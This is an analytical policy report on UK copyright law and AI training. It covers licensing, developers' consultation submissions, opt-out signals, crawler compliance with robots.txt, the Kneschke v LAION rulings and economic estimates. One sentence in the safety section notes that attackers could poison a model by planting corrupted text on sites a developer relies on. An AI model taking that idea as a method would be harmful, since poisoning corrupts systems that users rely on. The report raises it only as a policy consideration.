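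Right holders also differ over how to sell licences. The largest can negotiate directly, as Universal Music Group did with the AI music company Udio. Individual photographers have little chance of that, and the Association of Photographers thought collective licensing was likely to be their best opportunity. Under a collective licence, one organisation licenses the works of many owners and shares out the money. The Copyright Licensing Agency (CLA), which does this for books, journals and magazines, began selling a licence for commercial TDM in 2024 and planned another for AI training. CLA (2025) preferred option 1 and wanted developers to pay for works they had already copied. Most witnesses thought direct and collective licences could exist side by side. The Startup Coalition, a lobby group for young technology companies, said some small right holders had turned down start-ups in the hope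 of a deal with a bigger AI firm.

The case is weakest on whether licence income would reach individuals. Kretschmer, Meletti and colleagues (2025) warned in *Copyright and AI*, CREATe's response to the consultation, that money from licensing deals does not transparently become royalties for authors and performers. The Design and Artists Copyright Society said that many of the reported deals sell access to images and metadata rather than a copyright licence that benefits the artist.

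The amounts may also be tiny. Microsoft told the committee that the best models train on the equivalent of tens of billions of news articles. If a developer paid £1 billion for 20 billion articles, the average article would earn 5p before commission. Actual payments would vary widely, because developers pay more for scarce, high-quality material. Most deals so far also seem to have been for fine-tuning or retrieval. This helps the owner of a large news archive much more than someone with 200 pictures.

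This weakens the claim that licensing would protect creators' livelihoods, but not the argument for consent, since the right to refuse is worth having even for a photographer who never sells a licence. Directors UK and BECS proposed a right to fair payment from AI developers that individual creators could not sign away, with collecting societies handling the money. The committee suggested that ministers explore it. However, such a right would separate payment from permission. An actor who had assigned her rights to a producer would be paid when a developer trained on her performance, but she still could not prevent the training.

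## The case for wider access made by AI developers, start-ups and researchers

AI developers, start-ups and researchers asked for wider access to copyrighted work, but for different purposes. Large developers wanted to train general-purpose models without negotiating with every copyright owner. Start-ups wanted to build products without paying prices that only their bigger rivals could afford. Researchers and libraries mostly wanted to analyse material they had already paid to read.

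These groups tended to lobby together. At a House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee hearing on 9 December 2025, the Startup Coalition shared a panel with techUK, the technology sector's trade association, and the Computer and Communications Industry Association, whose members include some of the largest technology firms (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2025).

### Large developers

Google and OpenAI declined to attend a joint hearing of two Commons committees in February 2025 because the consultation was still open, according to Screen Daily. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, wrote to both companies with questions, and both replied on 2 April with their full submissions. This was a limited form of accountability, because the committee got the companies to explain themselves but had no power over what they did next.

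OpenAI's *UK AI and Copyright Consultation Summary* (2025) backed option 2, the broad exception with no opt-out. Google (2025) called option 2 the most competitive but recommended an amended option 3, with an opt-out, lighter disclosure rules and an extra exception for commercial research.

Both companies argued that a model learns patterns and does not store works. Google called training a "non-expressive" use. A computer may copy a text while measuring how often words occur together, but nobody reads or enjoys the text as a result. On this view, the owner loses nothing that copyright was meant to protect.

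This argument works well for a spam filter, which only decides whether a message is spam. It is weaker for an image generator, which can compete with photographers and occasionally reproduce their pictures. Google cited a study by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, who tried to extract 350,000 of the most duplicated images in a training set. They made 500 attempts at each image and got 94 near-duplicates, which Google reported as 94 out of 175 million attempts. That is about one in 3,700 of the images tested. The rate for an ordinary photograph should be much lower, because these were the images most likely to be memorised. Memorisation therefore looks rare, but even rare memorisation is hard to reconcile with Google's statement that there are "no copies of content in the model itself".

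The argument also does not cover the copies developers make before and during training. Google described these as copying only "in a technical sense", and wanted an exception because UK law does not clearly allow them.

Google also said that training on the open web "must be free". A model needs billions of examples and could do without any one of them, so nobody can work out a sensible price for a single article or photograph. In Google's view, publishers' right to refuse does not entitle them to payment. However, a collection can still be valuable when each work adds very little, and collecting societies exist to charge for large collections. Google made a better, practical objection that a society cannot license works it does not represent, and nobody knows who owns much of what a web crawler gathers.

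OpenAI put more weight on legal certainty. It said that companies commit billions to infrastructure only where the law clearly supports their work, and that fair use had made possible Stargate, its $500 billion plan for AI infrastructure in the United States. But American courts had not settled whether fair use covers training when OpenAI announced Stargate. Its decision to go ahead under favourable but uncertain law suggests that developers can accept some uncertainty if they expect to win. OpenAI also acknowledged that energy costs and planning rules affect where companies train.

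OpenAI objected to option 3 because it expected too many rights holders to opt out. It argued that if owners could reserve their rights easily and in bulk, most copyrighted data would become unavailable, and only companies with large stores of their own data could train advanced models. Developers would be in roughly the same position as under existing law, with extra compliance costs. Google thought opt-outs were workable and noted that over half of news publishers already blocked the main AI crawlers, though that figure also supports OpenAI's prediction that many owners would opt out.

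If most owners would refuse, though, OpenAI was asking the government to override their wishes, and it needed a public benefit large enough to justify that. Its best examples were translation, spam detection, medical research and climate modelling, which do not compete with authors but would also lose data under a general opt-out. In written evidence to the Lords committee, Microsoft made the more modest request of a commercial exception with an opt-out that applied only to training generative models. One of its examples was its own tool for detecting images of child abuse, which copies photographs to make digital fingerprints of them, and it would be absurd to let the owner of an abuse image opt out.

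OpenAI proposed three conditions instead of an opt-out. Developers would have to use lawfully obtained copies, keep them from being distributed or used for anything else, and take reasonable steps to prevent infringing output. It said the first condition would allow right holders to receive compensation. That may be true of a subscription archive, but not of pictures on an open website.

Both companies also said that if a user deliberately gets a model to reproduce a protected work, the user should be liable, not a developer that tried to prevent it. Google compared AI tools with photocopiers. The comparison is imperfect because a model that has memorised a picture can supply it to someone who has never had a copy, whereas photocopying requires the original.

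### Start-ups

Start-ups can argue more credibly than OpenAI that licensing protects the biggest firms, since OpenAI counted itself among the "medium-sized challenger companies" in a submission that also mentioned its $500 billion project. OpenAI's reasoning was still sound. The legal work for a licence costs a ten-person company proportionately far more than it costs Google. The largest technology companies also own games studios and television producers, so they have data they do not have to license from others and, according to OpenAI, would not license to competitors.

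Larger developers can train abroad. According to *Permission to learn*, a report by the think tank Onward, even Stability AI says it does so. Smaller firms that cannot do this must license the works they train on. The Startup Coalition gave evidence that some right holders turned start-ups away, which suggests that these firms face difficulties besides cost.

Many start-ups adapt existing large models rather than train their own. techUK (2026) wanted more clarity on TDM to attract investment in fine-tuning and deployment as well as development. Developers also told officials that copyright may constrain tools built on large models, according to the UK Government's *Copyright and artificial intelligence impact assessment*. Microsoft gave the example of a retailer that fine-tunes a model on customers' product feedback. A retailer could ask for permission in its terms and conditions, which weakens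 the example, but a start-up mining the open web has no contract with the people whose pages it copies.

OpenUK (2025), which represents people and companies working on open-source technology, preferred option 2. It complained that the Hargreaves Review, a government-commissioned study of intellectual property, had already called for greater certainty in 2011.

A broad exception would do less to help start-ups compete with larger developers than they might hope. Google, for example, would no longer have to pay licence fees either, and it would still have more computing power and private data. Not all start-ups want a broad exception. The witnesses in the House of Commons' *Oral evidence* (2025) included the chief executives of Human Native AI, which brokered licences between right holders and developers, and Liccium, which makes technology for declaring rights in digital works. A broad exception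 with no opt-out would remove much of the demand for both companies' services.

### Researchers and libraries

Researchers have the strongest case for wider access. Their institutions usually pay for the journals they want to mine, a drug study rarely competes with the papers it analyses, and a university cannot easily move its laboratories to the United States.

Section 29A, the existing exception, would let a university mine journals for its own non-commercial study of which existing medicines might treat other diseases, but not for a joint project with a drug company that meant to sell the result. Microsoft said that the exception has little practical use because British innovation routinely involves such partnerships. Kretschmer and colleagues also criticised the bar on sharing copies, which means that a second university wanting to check the study might have to assemble the whole collection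 again.

Libraries also complain about contracts. Knowledge Rights 21, a campaign backed by library organisations, commissioned a study of 100 contracts between scientific publishers and research institutions, published in 2023. More than half had terms meant to prohibit TDM, either directly or by means such as banning automated crawlers. These terms do not bind non-commercial researchers, but a librarian may not want to risk a dispute with a major supplier over them, and commercial partnerships have no such protection. Some contracts also require a university to destroy its data when a project ends, which makes the findings harder to check later.

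Publishers have meanwhile sold AI companies access to the same kind of material. In 2024 Taylor & Francis expected about $75 million from such deals and Wiley about $44 million. Universities may therefore have to pay extra to mine articles that their own staff wrote and reviewed, often with public money.

Large developers often cited scientific uses to support their proposals. Google described its medical models and a system that helps scientists generate hypotheses. Microsoft said that British firms were automating scientific discovery, citing the consultation response of the BioIndustry Association, which represents life-science companies. However, OpenAI did not answer the government's question about whether the existing research exception was still fit for purpose.

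Researchers disagreed on a remedy. BILETA, an association of technology law academics, preferred option 2. In Responsible AI UK's *response to the Public Consultation on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), researchers feared that strict copyright without exceptions would favour large technology and media companies, but also criticised a broad opt-out. Keller (2025), responding for the Open Future Foundation, supported option 3 as a sensible balance and questioned whether AI developers would be its main beneficiaries. The UK Government acknowledged that the responses from AI users, including researchers and heritage organisations, might not reflect the full variety of sectors that use AI.

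### A narrower exception

Kretschmer and colleagues propose allowing all research before a product reaches the market. If the government adopted this, the drug company and the university could work together from the start, and nobody would have to decide whether their motives were commercial. They would not have to disclose or license what they had used until they had a product to sell.

OpenAI says in its submission that developers cannot currently make a model "forget" what it has learned, which gives some support to the news publishers' worry about leverage. If the Leeds photographer refused a licence when an image generator was ready to launch, the developer would have to retrain it without her picture or release it anyway. One photographer is unlikely to stop a launch, so in practice she would be negotiating over a fee.

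An exception limited by purpose, such as the one ministers are gathering evidence on, would avoid this problem by excluding general-purpose models. It would need some checking, because a collection assembled for medical research could also be used to train a commercial chatbot. Checking seems manageable for universities, which already have to stay within the limits of section 29A, but harder for companies that do both kinds of work.

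Google's version is the least clear because the company asked for a commercial research exception without saying what would count as commercial research. Much of the work of building a new AI model is research in the ordinary sense. Unless Parliament defined the term tightly, a developer might use this exception to mine works whose owners had opted out of the other exception.

### How the industry framed its case

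Some terms recur across the submissions from technology companies and their allies:

| Term | What it asserted | Evidence offered | What it left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty | Companies need clear permission before they invest | OpenAI's Stargate project; the Hargreaves Review, cited by OpenUK | A clear duty to get a licence would also be certain |
| Competitiveness | Developers go where the law is looser | The examples of the US, Japan and Singapore; Google's figure of up to £400 billion in benefits from AI by 2030 | How much of that benefit depends on copyright |
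| Proportionality | Disclosure should be general and cheap to produce | Documents that developers already publish about their models | The cost to right holders of not knowing what developers used |
| Trade secrets | Detailed disclosure would help competitors and attackers | OpenAI's link to a report on AI and national security | Confidential disclosure to a public body |

Each term refers to a real concern, but the case for wider access relied most on certainty, which had the least evidence behind it. Kidron, in *Submission to the Data (Use and Access) Bill*, described the existing framework as requiring AI firms to seek a licence. If she is right, developers already have a clear rule and want a different one. They have a stronger complaint about less settled points of law, such as whether the exception for temporary copies covers training, but OpenAI told the government that this exception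 did not need clarifying.

The developers also had figures they did not supply. When the consultation asked what disclosure rules would cost, OpenAI referred to an earlier answer that contained no estimate. It left blank the questions about current licensing practice and its annual spending on licences, although it mentioned its partnerships with news organisations. Confidentiality clauses may have limited what it could say about individual deals, but even a rough total would have helped ministers judge its claim that licensing would slow AI development.

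The chairs of the two Commons committees replied that only the model itself would qualify as a trade secret (Maher, 2025, *‘Unsustainable status quo’*). That seems too narrow, since a carefully selected dataset can also be valuable and secret.

### Copyright and arguments about safety

Developers also raised security concerns in the copyright dispute. OpenAI said that publishing details of its data could have national security implications, and that restricting training data might harm the UK's security objectives. Google said that disclosure could equip "bad actors" to attack a model, and repeated this in its letter to MPs (Google, 2025). The danger is plausible, because an attacker who knows which websites a developer relies on could plant corrupted text there. But it is a much stronger argument against publishing a detailed list of sources than against showing one to a regulator in confidence.

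Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had connected copyright and developer accountability differently in the United States. In a filing to the US Copyright Office that defended limits on copyright, Anthropic (2023) cited its essay on AI safety and the trust it had set up as part of its governance. These references presented it as a responsible developer, which is a reason to trust its conduct generally but does not settle whether it should pay for books.

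The submissions from Google and OpenAI also covered labels for AI-generated content, which are meant to protect the public from deception. Both companies argued much as they had about copyright. Google favoured voluntary measures and wanted any legislation to be technically feasible and to protect trade secrets. OpenAI opposed labelling standards specific to the UK, as it had opposed disclosure rules stricter than the EU's. It also suggested that any disclosure rules should build on its system cards, documents describing a model's training data, testing and safety measures. OpenAI writes these itself and decides how much detail to include. However, labelling is a mild requirement, and a company that resists a British labelling standard might still accept independent tests for dangerous capabilities.

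The companies were more willing to accept new laws on digital replicas. OpenAI had supported the NO FAKES Act, an American bill against unauthorised imitations of people's voices and faces. Google wanted any such law to place liability only on individuals who spread harmful replicas, which would exempt the developers of the tools used to make them.

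## Could an opt-out have worked?

Option 3 would have let the Leeds photographer refuse AI training, but only if she said so in advance and in a form that software could read. Ministers preferred it in 2024 as a compromise. Creators objected that hardly anyone would manage to opt out, while several large developers objected that nearly everyone would. The EU has had an opt-out of this kind since its 2019 copyright directive, so there is some evidence about which prediction was right.

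### How a reservation works

The most widely used signal is robots.txt, a text file at the top level of a website that lists web crawlers by name and the pages each may fetch. To keep her site out of OpenAI's training data, the photographer would add one line naming GPTBot, the company's training crawler, and another disallowing the whole site. Compliance is voluntary. She also has to know which crawlers exist, because the rule applies only to those she names.

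Newer signals let websites refuse a particular use of their content, rather than a particular crawler. In 2025 Cloudflare, a company that protects and speeds up websites, introduced a line that sites can add to robots.txt to refuse AI training by anybody. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, is working on something similar. According to the UK Government, by March 2026 the task force had not agreed how to treat AI assistants that look up pages while they answer.

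A site-level signal does not stay with a picture when it is copied elsewhere, but metadata stored inside the image file can. Adobe told the government that its preferred standard could attach a "do not train" tag that would stay with a work wherever it appeared online. The Association of Photographers replied that anyone can edit such data later, and that platforms often remove it when somebody uploads a picture.

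With a registry, the photographer would record her pictures in a central database, and developers would check their datasets against it. This could cover copies that a developer had collected years earlier, from any site. But somebody would have to build and run the registry, and developers would have to recognise a cropped or resized copy as the same picture. Software for recognising content exists, and the record labels' trade body pointed out that the developers of Stable Audio Open, a sound generator, had used it to remove copyrighted music from their training data.

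The organisation that reads the opt-out signal may not be the one that trains the model. Common Crawl's crawler might visit the photographer's site in January, and a developer might download the collection in June without seeing her robots.txt file. Her opt-out would then keep her site out of the developer's download only if Common Crawl had respected it.

Right holders and developers disagreed about when and where a reservation should count. The Alliance for IP, which represents right holders, wanted it to apply "irrespective of when, where and how" somebody copied the work. Developers wanted location-based signals that they would read once, when they collected the data. OpenAI feared that otherwise every training run would need a new legal review, followed by removals and retraining.

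If a developer ignored a valid reservation, the exception would not cover its copying and the photographer could sue, as she can now. EU law also requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting reservations, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Kneschke vs. LAION*. The 2024 consultation asked what the consequences of ignoring a reservation should be in the UK.

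### An illustration with 1,000 pictures

Suppose the photographer has 1,000 pictures online, each in five copies. One copy is on her own site. The other four are elsewhere, perhaps on a news site, a customer's page, a social network and a blog that copied it without asking.

| Method | Copies carrying her refusal | Pictures with every copy covered |
|---|---|---|
| robots.txt on her own site | 1,000 of 5,000 (20%) | 0 |
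| Metadata, if half the copies elsewhere have lost it | 3,000 of 5,000 (60%) | About 63 |
| Registry, if developers recognise every copy | 5,000 of 5,000 (100%) | 1,000 |

The last column matters more than the middle one, because a developer needs only one copy of each picture. A developer that fully obeyed her robots.txt file could still collect all 1,000 pictures from other sites. The metadata row is based on the assumption that copies lose their tags at random, so one picture in 16 keeps its tag in all four places.

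Some of the other sites might also block AI crawlers, which would raise the 20%, but that would be up to their operators. The law could also make her refusal apply everywhere, as right holders wanted. Copying the other 4,000 copies would then be unlawful, but a crawler on the news site could not detect her refusal.

### Opting out after training

Suppose a developer downloaded her pictures in 2024 and finished training in 2025, and she opts out in 2026. If a reservation counts only when it is in place before the developer collects the data, hers comes too late for that model. Her robots.txt file would stop the next visit to her site but would not affect the copies already in the dataset.

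If a photographer's reservation counts from whenever she makes it, the developer would have to find and remove her pictures before the next training run. OpenAI says developers cannot remove what a model has already learned, so the 2025 model would stay as it was unless the law required retraining. One photographer's refusal would hardly justify retraining a large model, but thousands of late refusals would raise the question of retraining again at every run.

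She might have a separate claim if the model had memorised a picture. In the German song lyrics case against OpenAI, the Munich court held that the exception covers copies made while assembling training data but not works memorised in the model, according to the headnotes published by Gesetze Bayern (2025), Bavaria's legal database. On that reasoning, right holders do not need to have opted out if the model can reproduce their work. Most pictures leave no recognisable trace in the model, and for those the claim depends on the date of the opt-out.

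### Two opposite predictions

Many individuals sent the government a template response warning that small creators were "the least likely to reserve their rights". The Creators' Rights Alliance said that opting out large volumes of work would be impossible for individuals. If they were right, most work would have stayed available to AI developers, and option 3 would have worked much like option 2, the broad exception with no opt-out.

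Several developers of large models thought the technical problems could be solved, but worried that if rights holders could easily refuse, developers would need licences much as before. The government set out both scenarios in its March 2026 report and concluded that it could not forecast which would happen.

Both predictions could be right, because they are mostly about different right holders. A newspaper controls its own site, employs people who can edit robots.txt, and can sell a licence if it opts out. The photographer has none of these advantages. Developers also value some material more than the rest. If the owners of the best-maintained 5% of websites opted out, a developer could lose much of the text it most wanted. The other 95% of owners would be treated as having agreed, though many of them had never heard of the rule.

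### How many sites opt out

In *Who sets the consent signal?*, Lawenda (2026) checked 3,445,751 websites in Germany, Poland, Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic in October 2026. All five countries apply Article 4, the EU exception on which ministers modelled option 3. Only 45,837 sites (1.3%) had an opt-out from AI training, with rates ranging from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic.

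Popular sites opted out far more often. Of the 131 German sites among the world's 10,000 most popular, 31.3% opted out. Lawenda also cites earlier work that found 48% of the top news sites in ten countries blocked OpenAI's crawlers by the end of 2023. An audit of web data used for AI training, summarised in *terms.txt* (2026), found that by April 2024, restrictions on AI crawlers covered just over 5% of the text overall but more than a quarter of the text from the most actively maintained sites.

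The 1.3% is probably too low, because Lawenda took the list of sites from Common Crawl's records, which leave out most sites that block Common Crawl. In a random sample from the Slovak domain registry, 4.30% of 7,787 reachable sites opted out, compared with 2.94% of the Slovak sites on the list. Even in the random sample, more than 95% of sites had no opt-out.

Most owners also did not make the choice themselves. In the Czech Republic, 78% of opt-outs came from settings that companies had switched on for their customers. Nearly all of these were from Shoptet, a platform for online shops, which introduced its refusal of AI training in August or September 2026. Without Shoptet, the Czech opt-out rate would fall from 3.82% to 0.84%. Across the platforms Lawenda could measure, 60% to 95% of sites refused when refusal was the default, and at most 2.1% did when owners had to switch it on. On Squarespace,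 a website builder where owners have to switch it on, 0.19% of live sites did so.

These are counts of websites, many of them shops with little interest in copyright. But the gap between the two kinds of setting is so large that silence is poor evidence of consent, and a default refusal is not much better evidence of objection. Under option 3, the balance between right holders and developers would have depended heavily on the default settings of a few web companies. The developers' prediction would have come true for the big platforms' customers within weeks if those platforms had switched refusal on, and the creators' prediction would have come true if they had left it off.

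Some owners leave their sites open to AI crawlers because blocking them reduces traffic. PPC Land (2026), a marketing trade site, reports research from Rutgers and Wharton which found that news publishers who blocked AI crawlers lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks. The choice is harder when one crawler gathers pages for both search and AI training. Since 15 September 2026, Cloudflare has treated Google's main crawler as doing both, so customers who choose to block training also block that crawler. A photographer who finds clients through Google might reasonably decide not to opt out.

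### Do crawlers comply?

The most careful test comes from Duke University. Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, recorded visits by 130 self-declared bots to 36 university websites over 40 days. On one busy site they also ran four versions of robots.txt for two weeks each, ending with a ban on every page for most bots. A bot that obeyed the ban would fetch only the robots.txt file itself. For some of the AI companies' crawlers, this is the share of requests that complied:

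| Crawler | Company | Compliance with a full ban |
|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | OpenAI | 100% |
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic | 100% |
| Amazonbot | Amazon | 100% |
| PerplexityBot | Perplexity | 20% |
| Applebot | Apple | 4% |
| Bytespider | ByteDance | 3% |

Compliance generally fell as the rules became stricter, and 15 of 47 bots never checked robots.txt during the full ban. The results for individual crawlers are less certain, since some made few visits and scrapers can impersonate one another. In *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024), a six-month study on test websites, Applebot and six of the other eight AI crawlers that visited unprompted obeyed robots.txt. Bytespider ignored it in that study too.

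The labelled training crawlers of OpenAI and Anthropic seem to respect a refusal. Assistants that fetch pages to answer a user's question do so less reliably. PPC Land reports that TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge bots for access, found that in the first half of 2026 about 15% of these fetchers reached pages that European sites had disallowed. OpenAI warns in its documentation that robots.txt may not apply to such visits because a user started them. Anthropic says all its bots obey robots.txt.

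TollBit's earlier figures cover all AI bots. Its *State of the AI Bots* reports that 13% of their requests went against robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, and Digiday reported a TollBit figure of 30% for the last quarter. TollBit sells a remedy for the problem it measures, and it counts every request to a disallowed page as a breach, whatever the operator had promised. But all these studies may miss the worst offenders. The News Media Association told the government that some AI developers disguise their crawlers as human readers, and a site's logs would not identify those as AI bots.

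Site owners have begun to rely on blocking instead, which can work even when a crawler ignores robots.txt. Since 15 September 2026, Cloudflare has by default blocked training crawlers on new customers' pages that carry advertising. But blocking protects only the copies of a work on the site that uses it.

### The photographer who did object

The case of Robert Kneschke, a German photographer, shows what Article 4 requires in practice. In 2021 LAION, the non-profit behind the image datasets, downloaded one of his photographs from a picture agency's website while building a collection of 5.85 billion image-text pairs. According to CMS's *Vervielfältigung eines Fotos für Erstellung eines KI-Trainingsdatensatzes zulässig*, the agency's terms barred visitors from using "automated programs, applets, bots or the like" to download or scrape its content, which any human reader would have understood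 as a refusal.

In September 2024 Hamburg's regional court ruled for LAION against Kneschke under a separate exception for scientific research, but indicated that the agency's plain-language refusal was probably valid. On 10 December 2025 the higher regional court dismissed his appeal and disagreed on that point. It held that Germany's version of Article 4 covered LAION's copying, because nobody had shown that a machine could understand the agency's wording in 2021. According to ECIJA's *Germany* (2026), Kneschke could rely on his agency's refusal, but he had to prove that it was machine-readable at the time.

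The photographer would not have won the case with a better-drafted refusal. heise online's *AI Training* notes that the scientific exception has no opt-out, and the court held that LAION qualified for it. A research body can therefore build a dataset from works whose owners have refused, and companies can use it afterwards. LAION's dataset contains only links, so a commercial developer would have to download the pictures again and check for reservations then. A dataset that contained the pictures themselves would remove that check.

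The ruling concerns what software could do in 2021, and a court might well decide differently about a refusal written today, now that language models can read website terms easily. Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2* makes the same point about 2025. The judges also did not decide whether the exception covers the later training of a generative model. Germany's Federal Court of Justice is due to rule on 17 December 2026 on Kneschke's further appeal, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026).

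Other European courts have also struggled to decide what form a refusal should take. Lawenda cites a Dutch ruling that a robots.txt file was insufficient because it excluded only certain AI crawlers, while a Budapest court accepted robots.txt as a valid objection in a case about a search engine. National laws also differ. Poland requires a machine-readable format with metadata, while Slovakia sets no form. The European Commission consulted on a list of accepted protocols in December 2025 but had not published one by October 2026. Ministers had promised a clearer British version than the EU's, and they would have had to settle these questions without an agreed international standard to copy.

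### Who has to act first

The usual argument for an opt-out is cost. In the Meta-funded study *The Battle for Data*, Biga (2026) argues that requiring permission for every work gives too many people a veto, and that an opt-out spares developers most of the expense of asking. Biga adds that an opt-out needs standardised, machine-readable reservations to be effective. The argument is sound on cost, since nobody can negotiate individually with the owners of billions of web pages.

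But an opt-out moves much of that expense to the people whose work is at stake. Bovens's definition of accountability requires the actor to explain its conduct, but under an opt-out a photographer has to act before the developer owes her anything. She must learn that mining happens, choose a signal that a court will accept, and attach it to every copy before a crawler arrives. If a developer ignores the signal, she has to find out and then prove that it was working when her photographs were mined. A newspaper group could manage these steps, but most people with a camera and a website could not manage them all, and they would count as having agreed.

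Organisations can do some of this work for their members. GEMA, the German collecting society that brought the song lyrics case, changed its membership contract in May 2022 so that it could reserve rights on members' behalf. Its 2023 terms for online music also required licensees to declare a reservation, according to the judgment published by Gesetze Bayern. A songwriter in GEMA therefore gets protection on other people's websites without editing any files. This protection depends on the organisation making the reservation in the right form, which Kneschke's agency did not do.

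Developers could do more of the work of making an opt-out effective. A developer can build a tool once to check its data against a registry and run it over billions of works, whereas the photographer would have to tag 1,000 pictures and then watch over 4,000 copies she does not control. A fair version of option 3 would have needed a free registry, a legal duty on developers to consult it, and penalties for failing to. Without these, it could have worked for large publishers dealing with crawlers that already obey robots.txt, but for hardly anyone else. These measures would have allowed many more owners to refuse, and OpenAI's objection that an opt-out would leave developers roughly where they started would have become much harder to answer.

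## Would a looser copyright law have brought AI development to Britain?

Even an opt-out that worked would have taken something from right holders, and ministers justified that loss by the benefits they expected for Britain. They argued that if Parliament loosened copyright, developers would train their models in the UK, which would bring investment. That investment would make the wider economy more productive, because British firms would get better AI tools sooner.

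Any step in this argument could fail. A developer might keep training in Texas after the law changed, or train in Britain without hiring many people here. British firms can also use an AI tool wherever its developer trained it. The most careful attempt to test the argument is the UK government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the economic impact assessment that ministers published alongside the March 2026 report.

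### Why developers train abroad

Officials knew of no frontier model trained in a UK data centre. Google DeepMind, based in London, has produced leading models but trained them in other countries. In a database kept by the research group Epoch AI, UK companies developed about 11% of "notable models" in 2010–14, about 3% in 2020–24 and none in 2025.

Copyright is probably one reason AI development has happened outside Britain, given how many works a developer would have to license. The government concluded that existing law effectively prohibits the training of foundation models in the UK. Onward blames the same law for sending British firms' training overseas. It thinks that only option 2, a broad data-mining exception, or a carefully designed option 3, an exception that lets rights holders opt out, would do much for competitiveness.

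But the law did not get stricter while the UK's share of notable models was falling. Parliament even added the research exception in 2014. The same law may have become a bigger obstacle as models needed more data, but they also needed far more computing power and electricity. The government named energy costs and the availability of computing capacity as other likely causes, and said an exception could lead to a British frontier model only if these barriers came down too.

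American developers also have little legal reason to move, since they already rely on fair use at home, where UK copyright law does not apply. A British exception would remove one objection to training in the UK, but it would not give them anything they lack in the United States.

The European experience also suggests that a commercial TDM exception is not decisive. EU countries have one and the UK does not, yet the UK has the largest AI sector in Europe. An exception may still have some effect, since Britain also had strong universities and a head start.

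### What the government could and could not measure

The impact assessment compared each of the four options with existing law. Nobody knows how the market will develop under existing law, so officials used two baselines:

- **Limited licensing:** developers go on training in permissive countries and pay for few of the works that are openly available online.
- **Expanding licensing:** court rulings, new foreign laws or better blocking tools push developers to pay for more of them.

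For each option, officials described the likely effects on copyright owners, AI developers and AI users. They did not put a monetary value on any option or choose a preferred one, and said this was proportionate while the evidence was changing so fast. If ministers propose legislation, they will have to publish a full assessment with it.

Officials could estimate the size of the industries involved, but not how much a change in copyright law would affect them, partly because they knew little about licensing deals and the likely number of opt-outs. They also thought that developers might rely more on synthetic data, which AI models generate, and less on copyrighted work.

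A British exception would do most for AI investment in the circumstances where it did most harm to creators. If training in the United States remains free, the exception would change little for the largest developers and cost right holders relatively little, because the same companies would have copied their work anyway. If American courts ruled against the developers, Britain would become one of the few places where they could train without paying. More of them might come, but right holders would lose fees they would otherwise have received.

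One study found that technology and hardware firms spent 5.25% more on research and development in countries with fair use rules than in those with more restrictive rules. Research presented by the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA) found that AI investment was more intense in countries with flexible copyright, though the government noted that this does not imply causation. Countries with large technology industries may be more likely to adopt the laws those industries want.

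### From training to jobs and growth

Britain already earns money from frontier AI without hosting the training. The government estimated that frontier development contributed about £2 billion in 2024, much of it from people who design systems in Britain that their employers train elsewhere. Under the existing copyright law, the whole AI sector contributed about £12 billion that year, more than double its 2023 output.

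About a third of UK AI start-ups in one survey were considering leaving the country. More than 25% gave better funding or a larger market as the reason, and just over 10% mentioned regulation, which covers much more than copyright.

The government expects the biggest gains to come from firms using AI. Using OECD work, it estimated that adoption could add between £55 billion and £140 billion to the economy in 2030. Most of this does not depend on where developers train their models. Among businesses that use AI, 44% buy ready-made software and about 22% use AI developed in-house. Officials expected a broad copyright exception to have little effect on the availability, quality or cost of most models if developers kept training them abroad.

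Only about 1% of businesses told the Office for National Statistics that copyright-related legal risk was preventing or delaying their use of AI. The government pointed out that even a modest rise in adoption could be worth a lot. However, adoption rose from 16% of firms to 25% in a year without any change in the law.

### The estimates that lobbyists used

Companies and trade bodies that wanted an exception did put figures on its value. CCIA paid for Europe Economics' *Estimating the impact on investment of a commercial TDM exception* (2025), which put the cost of not having one at between £0.8 billion and £1.8 billion of AI investment in 2025 alone. That was 17% to 38% of the UK total. The calculation went like this:

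1. Global AI investment would reach $320 billion in 2025, and the UK would get its usual 2%, or $6.4 billion.
2. About two-thirds of this, $4.3 billion, depended on mining public data that might be under copyright. The proportion was the average answer in a survey of 500 people working in or investing in UK AI.
3. With an exception, the UK would get the full $4.3 billion. Without one, this kind of investment would either stay at its 2024 level of $3.2 billion or fall by 40% to $1.9 billion. The 40% also came from the survey.

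The lower estimate is one year of global growth, which Europe Economics assumed Britain would miss. But Britain had no commercial exception in 2024 either, and it still got its 2%. Europe Economics explained that investors may have been expecting the law to change, and that a firm refusal would disappoint them. This is plausible, but the whole result depends on that assumption about investors' mood. The survey question behind the 40% also began with the statement that firms could not train on public data without a risk of breaking copyright law.

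Microsoft paid for a study that produced a much larger figure. The consultancy Public First surveyed about 1,000 businesses and modelled how copyright rules would affect AI's contribution to the economy in 2035. In *Why text and data mining matters for Britain's businesses*, Ross (2026) reported a contribution of £510 billion under a broad exception and £290 billion if all copyrighted content needed a licence. Public First said Britain could lose the £220 billion difference. An exception with an opt-out and transparency rules, close to option 3, would add £60 billion less than the broad exception.

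The £220 billion is more than the government's highest estimate of the total AI adoption could add in 2030. The figures are for different years, but the gap is wide enough to call for caution. O'Malley, in *Britain seems to have taken the worst possible position*, calculated that £510 billion would raise GDP by around 15%.

The comparison is also misleading because Public First did not model existing law as it operates. Its licensing scenario resembles current UK law, which already requires permission for most commercial mining. But the scenario also assumes that new AI models would reach Britain later than they reach the EU, that everyday AI assistants would work less well in Britain, and that firms would avoid uploading documents to them. These effects fit a strict version of option 1 better than they fit current law. If most of these problems do not exist, an exception would add much less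 than £220 billion.

Public First left licensing income out of its model, though it said such effects were unlikely to make up the difference. Its claim that over a million UK businesses use specialised mining tools is also doubtful, because it applied the survey's 19% to roughly all UK businesses. Most of those businesses have no employees, and the survey excluded people who work alone.

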